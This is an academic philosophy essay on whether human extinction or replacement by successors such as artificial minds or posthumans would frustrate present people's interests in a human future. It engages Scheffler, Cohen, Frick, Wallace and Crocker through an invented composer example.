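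These doubts about harm don't directly threaten the claim that events after death can frustrate an interest. A stake in one's aims is enough for an interest, and the composer's aim goes worse without singers whether or not her life does. Hedonists may prefer to reserve "interest" for things that affect welfare. They would then say that she had an aim concerning the year 3000 but no interest in it, and the argument about successors would need restating in terms of aims. The restated argument could still conclude that extinction defeats those aims, but it would be harder to say that the defeat is a loss to her, and the argument would need some other reason for anyone to care about it.

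### Sacrifices for posterity

Some of the dead gave up a great deal for people who would live after them. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing human extinction would wrong those who made these sacrifices, because it would make the sacrifices less worthwhile. If so, letting humanity end could wrong someone even if everyone alive agreed to it.

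Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. Consider a nurse who ruined her health vaccinating people against smallpox. If the benefit is that people escaped the disease, her work succeeded long ago, and extinction in 2500 would not undo it. If the benefit must also keep reaching new people, extinction would cut it short, but only because those people would never be born, and nobody would catch smallpox as a result.

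One might treat this as a failure to deliver what the nurse worked for by saying that future people would miss out on the benefit of being born into a world without smallpox. Finneron-Burns rejected a similar claim about possible people in 2017. She also criticizes Kaczmarek and Beard's core argument for assuming, without support, that such "existential benefits" exist and are important.

Extinction can defeat the aim of some sacrifices whether or not existence benefits anyone. Suppose that a campaigner wants there to be human beings in a thousand years, so she tries to prevent a nuclear war and goes to prison for it. If humans die out in 2500, her aim fails. The same would be true of a composer who gave up a comfortable career to write for singers she would never meet.

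It is harder to say what anyone owes the campaigner because of her sacrifice. A father might ruin himself to pay for his son's training as a priest, and the son might still be free to become a plumber. It would be reasonable to feel sorry for the father if his hopes were disappointed, but the size of his sacrifice does not by itself oblige his son to become a priest.

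## Which present interests require people to exist in the future

Most of what people want for their own lives does not depend on anyone existing after them. The composer's wish for singers in the year 3000 does, but she is invented, and the argument about successors works only if real people have interests like hers. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that such interests are common, and that we overlook them because we take it for granted that there will be people after us. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.

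### Doomsday and infertility

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live out a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects you to be dismayed, even though you lose none of your own life. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes his remark that few of us would be likely to say "So what?" on the grounds that we would already be dead.

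According to Cholbi (2015), Scheffler concludes that we value more than our own experiences, because we will not experience anything that happens after we die. He also concludes that we do not value things only for their consequences. Timmerman explains in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that Scheffler's evidence for this second conclusion is that we would recoil from news of the asteroid without first working out whether the rest of history would have contained more good than bad. Timmerman doubts both conclusions. We would learn about the asteroid while alive, so it can spoil our present experiences, and people who recoil may be assuming that the future would have been good on balance. These doubts seem fair, but the argument about successors needs only the observation that people care, while they are alive, about what happens after they die.

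The asteroid would also kill any friends or children who outlived you, so your horror might be grief for them. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone becomes infertile but stays healthy, and the last people live out their natural lives. If this scenario still horrifies you, the reason can't be that it kills anyone.

Other explanations remain. Timmerman notes that people who wanted to become parents lose the chance. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that the people in James's novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. Timmerman handles such complications by stipulating that society holds together and people keep meeting their obligations. But this is hard to imagine, so someone picturing the last decades of an infertile world may still be reacting to the thought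 of eighty-year-olds nursing ninety-year-olds, which would be grim even for people who cared nothing about the centuries that followed.

Scheffler predicts that in either scenario people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives examples including earthquake prediction, rabbinical study and Cajun cooking. Following James, Scheffler even suggests that music, food and sex might lose some of their appeal.

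Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, describes his answer to whether a false belief in the human future would be as good for us as a true one. Suppose our activities have stopped mattering to us because we know nobody will come after us. An all-powerful being offers either to restore the human future, along with our justified belief in it, or to give us a drug that makes us believe in it falsely. Scheffler thinks we would not regard these as equally good, because after taking the drug we would be mistaken to value what we did. If he is right, people want there to be a future, just as the composer wanted her friend to deliver her songs and not merely to die believing he would.

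### Comparing later people with ourselves

Scheffler also makes the bolder claim that the existence of future people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival. He observes that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. Universal infertility, by contrast, would cause a global crisis.

Hiller thinks this reasoning is fallacious and gives an example. A woman sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose having all the fruit is worth 110 to her. If she loses the apples, she still manages quite well, so having only the oranges is worth 100. If she then loses the oranges too, she dies, which we can value at 0. Losing the apples reduced the value by 10 and losing the oranges reduced it by 100, so oranges seem far more valuable than apples. But if she had lost the oranges first, the same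 reasoning would have shown that apples were far more valuable.

In James's novel, the present generation will die, as it will in the real world, but nobody will follow it. People are horrified by the combination, so their horror doesn't show which part is worse. Johnston separately objects that a background condition for everything we value need not matter more than the things we value, since otherwise the Big Bang would matter more to you than your children do.

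These objections seem to defeat the bold claim, but they don't undermine the composer example. She needs only some stake in there being people in 3000, which can be much smaller than her stake in her own life. Hiller's example does suggest a qualification. If people alive today could live for another thousand years, some of them could sing her songs in 3000 even if nobody else were born. Her interest therefore requires that people exist then, and it requires new generations only because people die.

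### Work without beneficiaries or an audience

Scheffler's best-known example is cancer research. As Altshuler explains, the research should benefit many people, but probably after the present researchers are dead, so a researcher who expected no future generations would have little reason to continue. This is plausible, but work can lose its point without frustrating the worker's interests. If a researcher wants people not to die of cancer, extinction would satisfy that desire in a horrible way, by leaving nobody to die of it. She needs future people to exist only if she wants her work to save somebody.

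In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) distinguishes people who want to help future generations if there are any from people who might want future generations to exist so that they can help them. Trisel considers the second wish odd and self-serving, which may be a little harsh on someone who has spent thirty years on a vaccine and wants it to do some good. But the wish to help future generations if they exist is probably much more common, and extinction does not frustrate it. Nor does extinction frustrate many political projects, such as ending discrimination, because nobody would be left to suffer it.

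Timmerman thinks most people's projects are directed at people who already exist. He imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it or talk about it afterwards. While carving, she learns that everyone has become infertile. The same guests will still come and like the sculpture just as much. But Scheffler's view implies that she would think it less valuable than before, because nobody will carry on the tradition of sculpting after she dies. Timmerman thinks this reaction would be misguided, though he accepts that reasonable people disagree about it.

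He adds that people in either scenario could take up other, equally meaningful projects, so the lack of a future need not make their lives worse overall. The composer could write for this year's choirs. This might well compensate her, but it would not satisfy her interest in the songs she has already written for the distant future. Timmerman thinks it could still be appropriate for people to lament the lack of later generations, even if it was not bad for anyone on balance.

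Trisel is less sympathetic to people like the composer. He quotes William Faulkner, who said that a writer wants to leave a scratch on the "wall of oblivion" that somebody will see a hundred or a thousand years later. Trisel accepts that nobody can achieve this without future people, but he thinks the aim is unrealistic and compares wanting an everlasting influence to trying to jump to the moon. He thinks people begin by wanting to make something good, then want it to last, and finally judge whether it was worth making by whether it lasts. To show how unreasonable this test is, he imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. Her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. Anyone else there would be disgusted with him and pull her out.

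The example is convincing, since plenty of things are worth doing in the last two weeks of human history. Trisel also observes that achievements are events, and later events cannot undo them. If the composer wrote a beautiful song in 2026, it will always be true that she did. But an effort can be worthwhile even if one of its aims fails, so Trisel gives her a good reason not to despair without showing that she got what she wanted.

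Feinberg's point about unrealistic aims is more of a threat, because he thinks a want creates an interest only if the person can reasonably hope it will come true. That seems to rule out an interest in being remembered forever. It is less clear whether it rules out an interest in being remembered for a thousand years. People still read Homer, but hardly any of his contemporaries would have had such a hope fulfilled.

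### Four reasons to care about later generations

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler sorts our reasons for caring about later generations into four kinds. They differ in what they lead people to want, so not all of them produce an interest like the composer's.

Scheffler's "reasons of interest" come from activities whose value depends on there being people later. Suppose a scholar begins a dictionary that will take three generations to compile. Her work on the letter A has a point partly because others will finish the dictionary. He thinks we have an interest in later people surviving partly because they already matter to us, so the interest is not merely selfish.

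People can want humanity to survive out of love, even if they have no project that depends on it. Someone who loves a friend is distressed at the thought of the friend being harmed, and Scheffler thinks that many people love humanity in a similar way. A retired bus driver who has never created anything that could outlast him might be heartbroken to learn that there will be no more children. According to the Pomona College notes, Scheffler says that the survival of others matters to us "in its own right" as well as for what depends on it.

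Reasons of valuation come from the other things we value. Scheffler holds that valuing something usually includes wanting it to continue. Altshuler mentions home brewers, who may start for the fun and the beer but, as they grow more committed, tend to want there to be brewers after them. Their interest is in brewing itself, and it requires future people only because brewing needs people to do it.

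The remaining kind is reciprocity. Suppose a forester plants oaks that nobody will cut for a hundred and fifty years. Later people will depend on her for timber, and she depends on them to give the planting a point. Scheffler thinks this mutual dependence gives her a reason to treat them well, just as two people who help each other have reasons to keep doing so. But it doesn't seem to give her a new interest in their existence, because she depends on them only to satisfy the interest she already had in somebody using the trees.

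Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks Scheffler relies too heavily on contribution. Metz argues that much of the meaning in our lives plausibly comes from being attached to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it. Other critics had instead replied to Scheffler that people could find enough meaning in helping themselves and those they already love. Metz's account fits the bus driver better than the scholar, and it avoids Trisel's charge of self-importance because the bus driver isn't asking anyone to remember him.

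Attachment suits the argument about successors well because people can be attached to humanity itself rather than to some job that humans happen to do. But a real attachment is hard to tell from a warm feeling. The man who hoped for humanity's survival after reading an article about it probably has only the feeling. The bus driver's grief suggests a deeper attachment, though he might not have known he had it until he heard the bad news.

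### Unfinished business

In 1978, Jonathan Bennett rejected the idea that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. He thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because the story had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were not yet complete. He regarded this as a personal preference that other people need not share.

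Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn the preference into a reason. He contrasts Bennett's thought, which is about making progress towards a goal, with Scheffler's view, which he thinks is mainly about preservation. If all we wanted was for later people to keep doing what we value, each generation could be content with a culture that never changed. Knutzen's main example is science, which can make progress towards its goal, the systematic comprehension of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, and mentions that Picasso reportedly said, when he visited the Lascaux cave, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

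The goal has to be worth reaching for some independent reason, since, as Knutzen points out, nobody has a reason to finish a valueless project merely because it is under way. Goals such as feeding everybody give us reasons to feed people if there are any, but no reason to make sure that there are some. This resembles the point about the cancer researcher, and it rules out many of the goals people might list as humanity's business. Knutzen thinks the search for intelligent aliens is a better candidate.

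Knutzen imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes to explain how people can share in a result they don't live to see. Only one runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. In the same way, a physicist today could share in the discovery of a unified theory of physical forces, even if somebody else makes it in 2300. If humans went extinct in 2200, nobody would make the discovery, so she could not share in it.

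Knutzen considers the worry that completing science is pointless unless it makes people better off. Suppose a chain of people held lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, although nobody would ever see it and they would get nothing out of it. Forming the chain would be a waste of time, and perhaps completing science would be too. Knutzen replies that science is organised around something worth having, and that people take part in it and care about it. He also thinks future discoveries would be meaningful to make even if they left everyone's welfare unchanged, and I suspect most scientists would agree.

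Knutzen accepts that the business could one day be finished, and that this reason against extinction would then no longer apply. He is trying to explain only part of why extinction would be bad. His account also does little to explain the composer's interest. If art has no point of completion, her songs don't need anyone to complete them, and she wants people to go on singing.

### How many people have these interests

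Scheffler often writes about what "we" value, and Hiller doubts that he can settle this by reflection alone. Trisel offers the economist Lester Thurow as a counterexample. An earlier speaker at a symposium had compared the 4.5 billion years of the Earth's history to a flight once around the world. Thurow replied that he didn't care whether man stayed on the plane for another eight feet (a little under three centuries on that scale) or another three circuits.

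The best-known survey is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which reports several studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. They then said which step was worse, the one from the first outcome to the second or the one from the second to the third. In one study, just under a quarter chose the step to extinction. The share was nearly half when the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them, and about three quarters when the researchers told respondents that survivors would go on to a very long and much better future.

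Someone could want very much for there to be people in 3000 and still think that the deaths of billions are the worse part of a catastrophe, so these results don't show that only a quarter of people have an interest in humanity's survival. The sterilisation version, which resembles Scheffler's infertility scenario, largely removes that problem. Even there, about half the respondents did not treat the end of humanity as the bigger step, so we should be cautious about assuming that nearly everyone would react as Scheffler does.

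The options in this study did not include successors to humanity, so we can't tell whether respondents cared about human beings in particular or just about somebody existing. The survey that Daily Nous publicised covers what we should think if a new species of humans replaces us, but it is a survey of philosophers, who may not be typical.

### How far ahead the interests reach

In the film *Annie Hall*, a nine-year-old boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Johnston notes that the boy's reaction would be much less silly if the universe had six months left, and suggests that our self-regarding reasons may require humanity to last only a few generations after us. Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has final value, similarly observes that personal concern for later people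 fades over the centuries.

Extinction in a million years would not frustrate an interest in something that will happen within three generations. If the scholar's colleagues finish the dictionary in 2110, she has what she wanted, whatever happens afterwards. Extinction in 2500 would frustrate the composer's interest, but not the scholar's, or that of a grandmother who hopes that her great-grandchildren will use her recipes. It would not frustrate most of the interests in this section, because the composer is unusual in having chosen so distant a date.

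Someone might object that the interests form a chain. If the scholar's work is worthwhile only because of the next generation's work, and theirs only because of the following generation's, the failure of the last generation's projects might undermine the projects of every earlier generation, including ours. Johnston wonders whether the human future would then be "a kind of Ponzi scheme". Scheffler thinks that people value their place in a chain of generations. But Handfield, in *A good exit*, follows Antti Kauppinen in assuming that our projects need others to pursue them for only a substantial but finite time. Handfield also remarks that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. This seems right, since Plato has already had more than two thousand years of readers.

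Handfield thinks extinction does most harm of this kind to the last few generations, whose projects it cuts short. Lenman compares them to a couple who have planned on having children and discover that they can't. But some generation has to be the last, and Handfield quotes Lenman's conclusion that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this misfortune occurs.

Handfield argues that there is still a reason to delay extinction. Suppose humans could die out in 2500 or in 2600. People living in 2480 would prefer 2600, because their projects would have another century to run. People living in 2580 would then have their projects cut short instead, but most of them would never have existed if humanity had ended in 2500, so the delay does not make them worse off. Each postponement therefore benefits some people without harming anyone in this respect. Handfield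 does not think this always settles the matter. If life eventually became wretched enough, it might be better from an impartial point of view for humanity to end, and the last people could face a tragic conflict between that impartial judgment and their own attachments.

The composer still has a complaint despite Lenman's point, because her complaint is not about what is better from an impersonal standpoint. But it gives nobody a reason to prevent an extinction in 3500, although people living in 3490 may have very serious complaints of their own.

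### The interests that remain

Several kinds of present interest do seem to need somebody in the future.

| What a person wants | Who has to exist | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| An audience for her own work | Readers, listeners or performers | Until the date she hopes for, which is rarely as distant as 3000 |
| The survival of a craft or tradition | People who practise it | Often a few generations, sometimes with no definite end |
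| The completion of a long project | People able to carry it on | Until they finish |
| That her efforts should actually help somebody later | People who benefit | Until the help arrives |
| The survival of humanity, to which she is attached | Human beings | Indefinitely, though her concern may fade with distance |

Only the last row mentions human beings as such. We can't tell from Scheffler's scenarios whether the "people" in the other rows have to be human, because neither scenario leaves any successors. The asteroid kills everything on Earth, and Timmerman adds to the infertility scenario that no sentient life ever exists on Earth again after the last human dies. Hiller's warning about combinations applies here too, since our horror at these endings might be mostly about there being nobody at all, rather than about there being no humans.

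A better test would suppose that everyone becomes infertile in 2450, but that conscious artificial minds then take over the physics, the brewing and the singing. Someone who found this much less upsetting than Scheffler's version probably has role-directed interests, while someone equally upset by both might have an interest that only human beings could satisfy.

Trisel discusses machines as an audience in response to the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who suggest that intelligent machines could be our heirs and carry human values into the distant future. He objects that if we program machines to clap after reciting our writings, we are just clapping for ourselves. This objection is persuasive for machines that clap on command, but less so for a mind that could have disliked the composer's songs and turned out to love them.

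## Why a successor might not satisfy an interest in the future of humans

The composer and her brother, who also writes songs, each write down a hope. Hers is "Human beings sing my songs in the year 3000", and his is "Someone who understands my songs sings them in the year 3000". If a human choir that understands the music performs both sets of songs that year, both hopes are fulfilled. A choir of artificial minds that understands the music just as well would fulfill only the brother's hope.

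An interest in some state of affairs is satisfied only if that state of affairs comes about. A being could understand a song without being human, so a nonhuman successor could satisfy one person's interest in the song being understood in the future without satisfying another person's interest in humans understanding it.

Most people never write the sentence down, though. A composer who hopes that "people" will sing her songs has probably never thought about anyone else singing them, so we can't tell from her words whether she is more like the sister or the brother.

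### A substitution test

To find out, we can ask her whether anything she wanted would still be missing if she knew that a successor would sing the songs as well as any human being, with the same understanding and feeling. A man who asks for a nurse to sit with his mother at night would probably be just as happy with a retired doctor, because he wants somebody kind and competent. But if he asks for his brother to sit with her, a kind and competent stranger may not satisfy him.

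If nothing is missing, the composer's interest was role-directed, and she mentioned human beings only because she assumed nobody else could fill the role. If something is missing, she may be pointing to a part of the role that we left out. She might complain that the successors never run out of breath, when half the excitement of her long phrases is that the singer nearly does. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace makes a similar point about genetic enhancement. He thinks our biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, which might no longer seem valuable if we changed those limits too dramatically. If this is her complaint, the successors are not yet singing the songs as well as humans would. We should then imagine successors who run out of breath when humans do, and ask her whether anything is still missing.

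We can keep improving the successors in this way until she has no complaints about how they play the role. If something she wanted is still missing, that is evidence of an interest they cannot satisfy. Being human is the only requirement we can't add to the role, because then no successor could play it and there would be no point in asking whether one could.

Her answer is easy to misread. She might think the artificial choir would be better than any human choir, and even prefer that future overall, but she still would not have got the human singers she wanted. Thinking about the artificial choir might also make her stop caring whether the singers are human, and it may be hard to tell whether her answer reflects the interest she already had or a new one. Her answer also does not settle whether such an interest is a mere prejudice.

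A composer who wants her songs sung in the future might accept some of these successors and not others. She feels that nothing is missing when she imagines our distant evolved descendants singing them, since nobody ever handed the songs to strangers. She hesitates over the engineered posthumans, although they also descend from us, because she dislikes the thought of somebody redesigning the singers. The uploaded mind seems to her an odd singer, but it remembers learning the song in a classroom, and she is inclined to count it as the pupil who sat there. The artificial minds learned from human music, but none of them had a human parent or childhood, and she says that the singers she wanted are not there. She says the same of the unrelated species that found the archive, though their effort touches her.

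The people grown from stored DNA fit her sentence exactly, yet she may be less content with them than with the evolved descendants, who might not belong to our species. If so, she also wanted an unbroken succession of singers, which her sentence didn't mention. Another composer might be delighted by the people grown from DNA and regard the evolved descendants as strangers.

### Satisfying, compensating and outweighing

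*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) describes a family whose old dog, Jessie, has arthritis. A friend offers them a puppy, Sally, who is friendlier and could play more with the younger children. Suppose instead that Jessie has already died and the family takes Sally. Sally may make up for the loss, and after a year the family may be happier than before.

Enough of one good can compensate for the lack of another, but no number of puppies would satisfy the family's interest in Jessie's living. Even if Sally has made up for everything, the family can still be sorry about Jessie. They would have had nothing to be sorry about if Jessie had recovered.

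Compensation also has to reach whoever suffered the loss. If the puppy had gone to the neighbours, it would not have compensated the family. Likewise, a billion happy artificial minds in the year 3000 do not compensate the composer, unless she also wanted there to be happy minds. Their happiness might outweigh her loss, in which case an impartial judge ought to choose their existence, but she would still be uncompensated.

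A successor could make up for some of the composer's loss if she has more than one interest, as many composers probably do. She may want listeners who understand her, whoever they are, and also want human singers. A choir of artificial minds would satisfy the first interest and frustrate the second. She might agree in advance to settle for this, and people who have agreed to settle for something usually have less to complain about, but she would only be settling if she had wanted something else.

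### The charge of triviality

A critic may object that this argument is too easy, since we can word any interest so that only one thing satisfies it. If the composer had written "Left-handed Norwegians sing my songs in the year 3000", a choir of right-handed Danes could not have satisfied her interest, but only because of how she worded it. That would tell us nothing new about Danes. Similarly, if she had written "People born before 2050 sing my songs", even her great-great-grandchildren could not have satisfied it.

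The critic is right about the logic, but writing a sentence that describes an interest does not give anyone that interest. The composer's interest depends on what she would recognise as getting what she wanted. If she would accept equally good Danes without objection, she did not care about having Norwegians in particular.

The composer might insist on left-handed Norwegian singers. Danes would then leave her interest unsatisfied, but if she could not explain why the singers had to be Norwegian, we might reasonably treat her insistence as a whim. A widow who has lost her wedding ring may also refuse an identical one, but she can explain that she wants the ring her husband put on her finger. So the composer needs to explain why it matters to her that the singers are human, and G. A. Cohen, Johann Frick and Wallace each suggest an explanation.

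### Keeping what we have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, as a widow values her wedding ring.

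*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* illustrates the idea with a case in which Michelangelo carved his David from a uniquely rare material and could now destroy it to carve an even more beautiful Eve from the same material. Cohen's view implies that he should not, because we should care about this particular statue and not only about its beauty. Cohen allows that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement, but he thinks we should still lament the loss.

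Cohen applied this to human beings. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* quotes him as saying that one reason to preserve them as they are is that they have a certain form of value, and another is that "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because he sees them as part of the package we cherish. This is the right sort of explanation for the composer. She need not think humans are better than posthumans, just as the widow does not think her ring is better than other rings.

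David, however, already exists, while nobody who will be singing in the year 3000 does, so the composer can't be attached to those particular people. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, raises a problem that makes this difficulty worse. Suppose that a thing will go out of existence whatever we do, and that we can choose only which of two equally valuable things replaces it. According to Bader, Cohen's view then seems to imply that something should fill the place, but not which thing. Everyone now alive will be dead by 3000. If we could choose whether human beings or equally valuable artificial minds came after them, either would fill the place, and the composer would have no reason of Cohen's kind to prefer the humans.

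Bader also objects to how the bias works. He takes Cohen to be giving existing things extra value because they exist, so that we should replace a thing only if its replacement is better by more than this extra value. Suppose humanity is worth 100, plus 20 for existing. Successors worth 110 would then not be enough of an improvement to justify replacing us. But if they replaced us anyway, they would gain extra value for existing too, and if that were also 20, their total would be 130 against our 120. On this view, we ought to dread the replacement beforehand and, looking back, be glad of it or at least not mind. Bader thinks this is a defect, and suggests saying instead that existing things have a status we must respect.

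The composer can set these calculations aside because they measure how much a loss matters, not whether there is one. Even if successors with a value of 130 justified replacing us, they would not be the singers she wanted.

Restoration is harder for Cohen to explain. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that we have a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, and could recover the lost original by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks we should be loyal to the original. But a principle of preserving existing valuable things gives us a reason to keep the fake and no reason to recover the original. The same problem arises with the people grown from stored DNA, since in the year 2700 there are machines but no human beings. If growing humans again meant dismantling some of the machines, and the machines were valuable for their own sake, Cohen's principle,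 as Nebel states it, would favour keeping the machines, even though the composer would want the humans back.

Nebel is more persuaded by Scheffler's view that our reasons to preserve valuable things come from our attachment to them. We can't be attached to things that don't exist yet, so we can't now be attached to the posthumans of 2900, however lovable they turn out to be. This seems closer to the composer's situation. It also fits a second example in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, in which Michelangelo has just finished the Eve and wants to break it up to make something better. That seems much less bad than breaking up the David, although the Eve exists too and is more beautiful. The paper attributes the difference to people having no history with the Eve.

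Nebel prefers a third view, on which we should preserve certain things because their preservation is good for them. He is inclined to think that even grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture. On this view, the end of humanity might be bad for humanity itself, if humanity can fare well or badly. The earlier claim that nothing is bad for a painting is more natural, and Nebel does not insist on his broader view. A misfortune for humanity would still be separate from the composer's misfortune, and could occur even if nobody had ever cared about the species.

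### Humanity's final value

The problem about future singers arises because none of them exists yet. But humanity exists now, and the composer might be attached to it as people are attached to a college that has replaced all its members many times. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) explains Frick's view that humanity itself has value for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that recognising this value properly involves caring whether humanity continues. This would explain why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but do not want as many people as possible to be alive at any one time.

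Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves such treatment, since Cohen's bias is supposed to protect things that are valuable on the whole and we are capable of profound evil. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust it would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen adds that conservatives about value have their own reason to object to humans, who are destroying other species at a rate comparable to the great mass extinctions. New species may eventually evolve to replace the lost ones, as they have before, but that is little comfort to someone who wanted to keep the old ones. These are serious doubts about whether humanity ought to survive, but they matter less to the question of what would satisfy the composer, because people can remain attached to a family that has behaved terribly.

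Frick also has to explain why successors could not replace humanity. If humanity has final value because of its capacities, then conscious artificial minds with the same capacities should have final value too. Those capacities may be unique to us now, but they wouldn't be once something else had them. So they explain why humanity is worth caring about, but not why someone should want humanity in particular. Similarly, a husband's good qualities don't explain why his wife would refuse to exchange him for another man who has them.

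Frick may be able to explain why a successor would not satisfy this interest, because he thinks humanity is more than a set of capacities or a biological species. According to Wallace, he includes "our sense of history, cultural traditions, relationships between parents and children" in what is valuable about humanity. An artificial mind could have all our abilities without having been part of any of this.

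These additions matter if generations know nothing about their predecessors. Suppose human beings survive to the year 3000, but from 2500 onwards machines bring up each generation in isolation and destroy everything the previous one made. These people are our biological descendants and are as intelligent as we are, but none of them has heard of Hildegard of Bingen or of their own grandparents. The species has not gone extinct, but much of what Frick values has disappeared.

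The composer's interest is not satisfied in this future either. If a girl in 3000 hummed a tune that matched one of the songs note for note by coincidence, she probably would not be singing the composer's song. To sing it in the sense the composer cares about, she would have to have got it from the composer somehow, through a teacher or an old score. So the composer's interest always included a historical connection, even though her sentence mentioned only human beings.

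### A species with a past

Scheffler suggests that people typically love humanity. Wallace argues that they love a species in more than the biological sense, one whose history has sustained a complicated set of cultural and personal meanings. Loving humanity in this sense leads people to care about later generations, but Wallace does not think it gives them reasons to care directly about what happens to individual future people. The composer can therefore love humanity, which already exists, and want it to continue without having to love singers who haven't been born.

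This gives the composer a good reply to the charge that her interest is trivial. Everyone who taught her to sing was human, and so was everyone who ever wrote or misremembered a folk song. When she says that she wants human singers, she means the beings among whom everything she cares about has happened, not animals with a certain number of chromosomes. She would have such a history with left-handed Norwegians only if she had grown up among them.

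Metz suggests that people find meaning in their attachment to humanity's flourishing, but human beings could do well in one sense while humanity, as Wallace describes it, did badly. Wallace mentions, as a bare possibility, that the social conditions that met most people's basic needs might be hostile to real cultural achievement. A composer who saw that people in 3000 were well fed but never sang might think that part of what she loved was already gone.

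However, Wallace's description combines a species with a history. The two have always gone together, so nobody has had to choose between them, but in several of the six cases one continues without the other.

### Kind, lineage or shared history

Someone who says she wants humanity to survive might be attached to a certain type of body and mind. If, by an enormous coincidence, beings exactly like us evolved on a distant planet just as the last person on Earth died, an attachment purely to the type would be satisfied. But probably few people on Earth would find this much of a consolation, since these beings would have no connection to us.

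A successor might be connected to us by descent. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, quotes Jonathan Bennett, who wanted the human story to continue. Bennett's preference was for there to be animals "descended from members of my species", rather than animals that fitted some general biological or psychological description. Read literally, this includes descendants who are nothing like us.

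Scheffler's view is more demanding. He writes that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". For him, humanity survives only if each generation is related in familiar ways to those before and after it, so it isn't enough for human beings to exist at some time in the future. He doesn't think any particular family line matters, and he calls it reductionist to understand the relation only as biological descent. If Scheffler is right, the people grown from stored DNA would not give us everything we want, because no generation before them produced them in a familiar way.

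Crocker thinks that the connection could be very unfamiliar. We might clone human beings from Egyptian mummies, or even from the bones of the very early *Homo sapiens* found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The clones would be born thousands of years after the people they were cloned from, but Crocker sees no reason not to love them as members of our species. This seems right, and it suggests that "familiar ways" is too strict. But it doesn't show that descent is unimportant, because a clone made from a mummy still has a human origin. To show that descent is unimportant, we would need to love beings who had no human origin.

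In one of Crocker's cases about culture, aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their children in complete ignorance of everything on Earth. The descendants would be as human as we are. Crocker thinks we would still want good things for them, and might even send them parcels, but that most of Scheffler's other reasons for caring about later generations would not apply, because these people would share none of our projects or aspirations.

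In another case, everyone on Earth has become infertile, and the youngest people are in their seventies when a crash strands a group of aliens there. The aliens have run out of things to read, so they eagerly take up human culture. They soon argue with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man called Bob with his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret the end of their species, but less than if their culture were ending too. He concludes that Scheffler's reasons have more to do with culture than with human generations.

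In Crocker's example, the aliens take over human culture about as well as anyone could wish, which removes some of the last humans' regret. The regret that remains is equally important, because the example is close to a test of whether successors can substitute for humans. If the last humans still feel that something is missing, they wanted something besides the survival of their culture. The example supports both the claim that successors can satisfy some of our interests and the claim that they leave others unsatisfied.

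Crocker says less about artificial intelligence, but he thinks that how we should feel about its preserving our culture would depend almost entirely on whether it could be conscious. Consciousness can't be the only thing that matters, though, because his aliens are presumably conscious and he allows that people would still feel some regret. Someone could be quite sure that an artificial choir was conscious and still miss the human one.

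The composer could also be attached to a shared history, and then successors might satisfy her interest without being descended from us. People can take up a history long after it was interrupted. Nobody could read the cuneiform tablets of ancient Mesopotamia for well over a thousand years, but scholars learned to read them in the nineteenth century, and *Gilgamesh* has had readers ever since. The unrelated species that found our archive would be in a similar position, although the scholars had human childhoods to help them understand what they read. Artificial minds formed by our music and writing might have a stronger claim to share that history, because they would never have been outside the tradition.

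A history can also survive some changes and not others. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* discusses Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford, whose identity he wanted to preserve, though not its every detail. The college has installed electricity and moved from quills to computers without becoming a different sort of place, but turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. The paper calls a change "organic" if it doesn't rupture our sense of heritage. Slowness is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a change to be organic. A glass tower in the middle of the quad would look just as wrong if it took fifty years to build, and electricians could do their work unobtrusively in a week.

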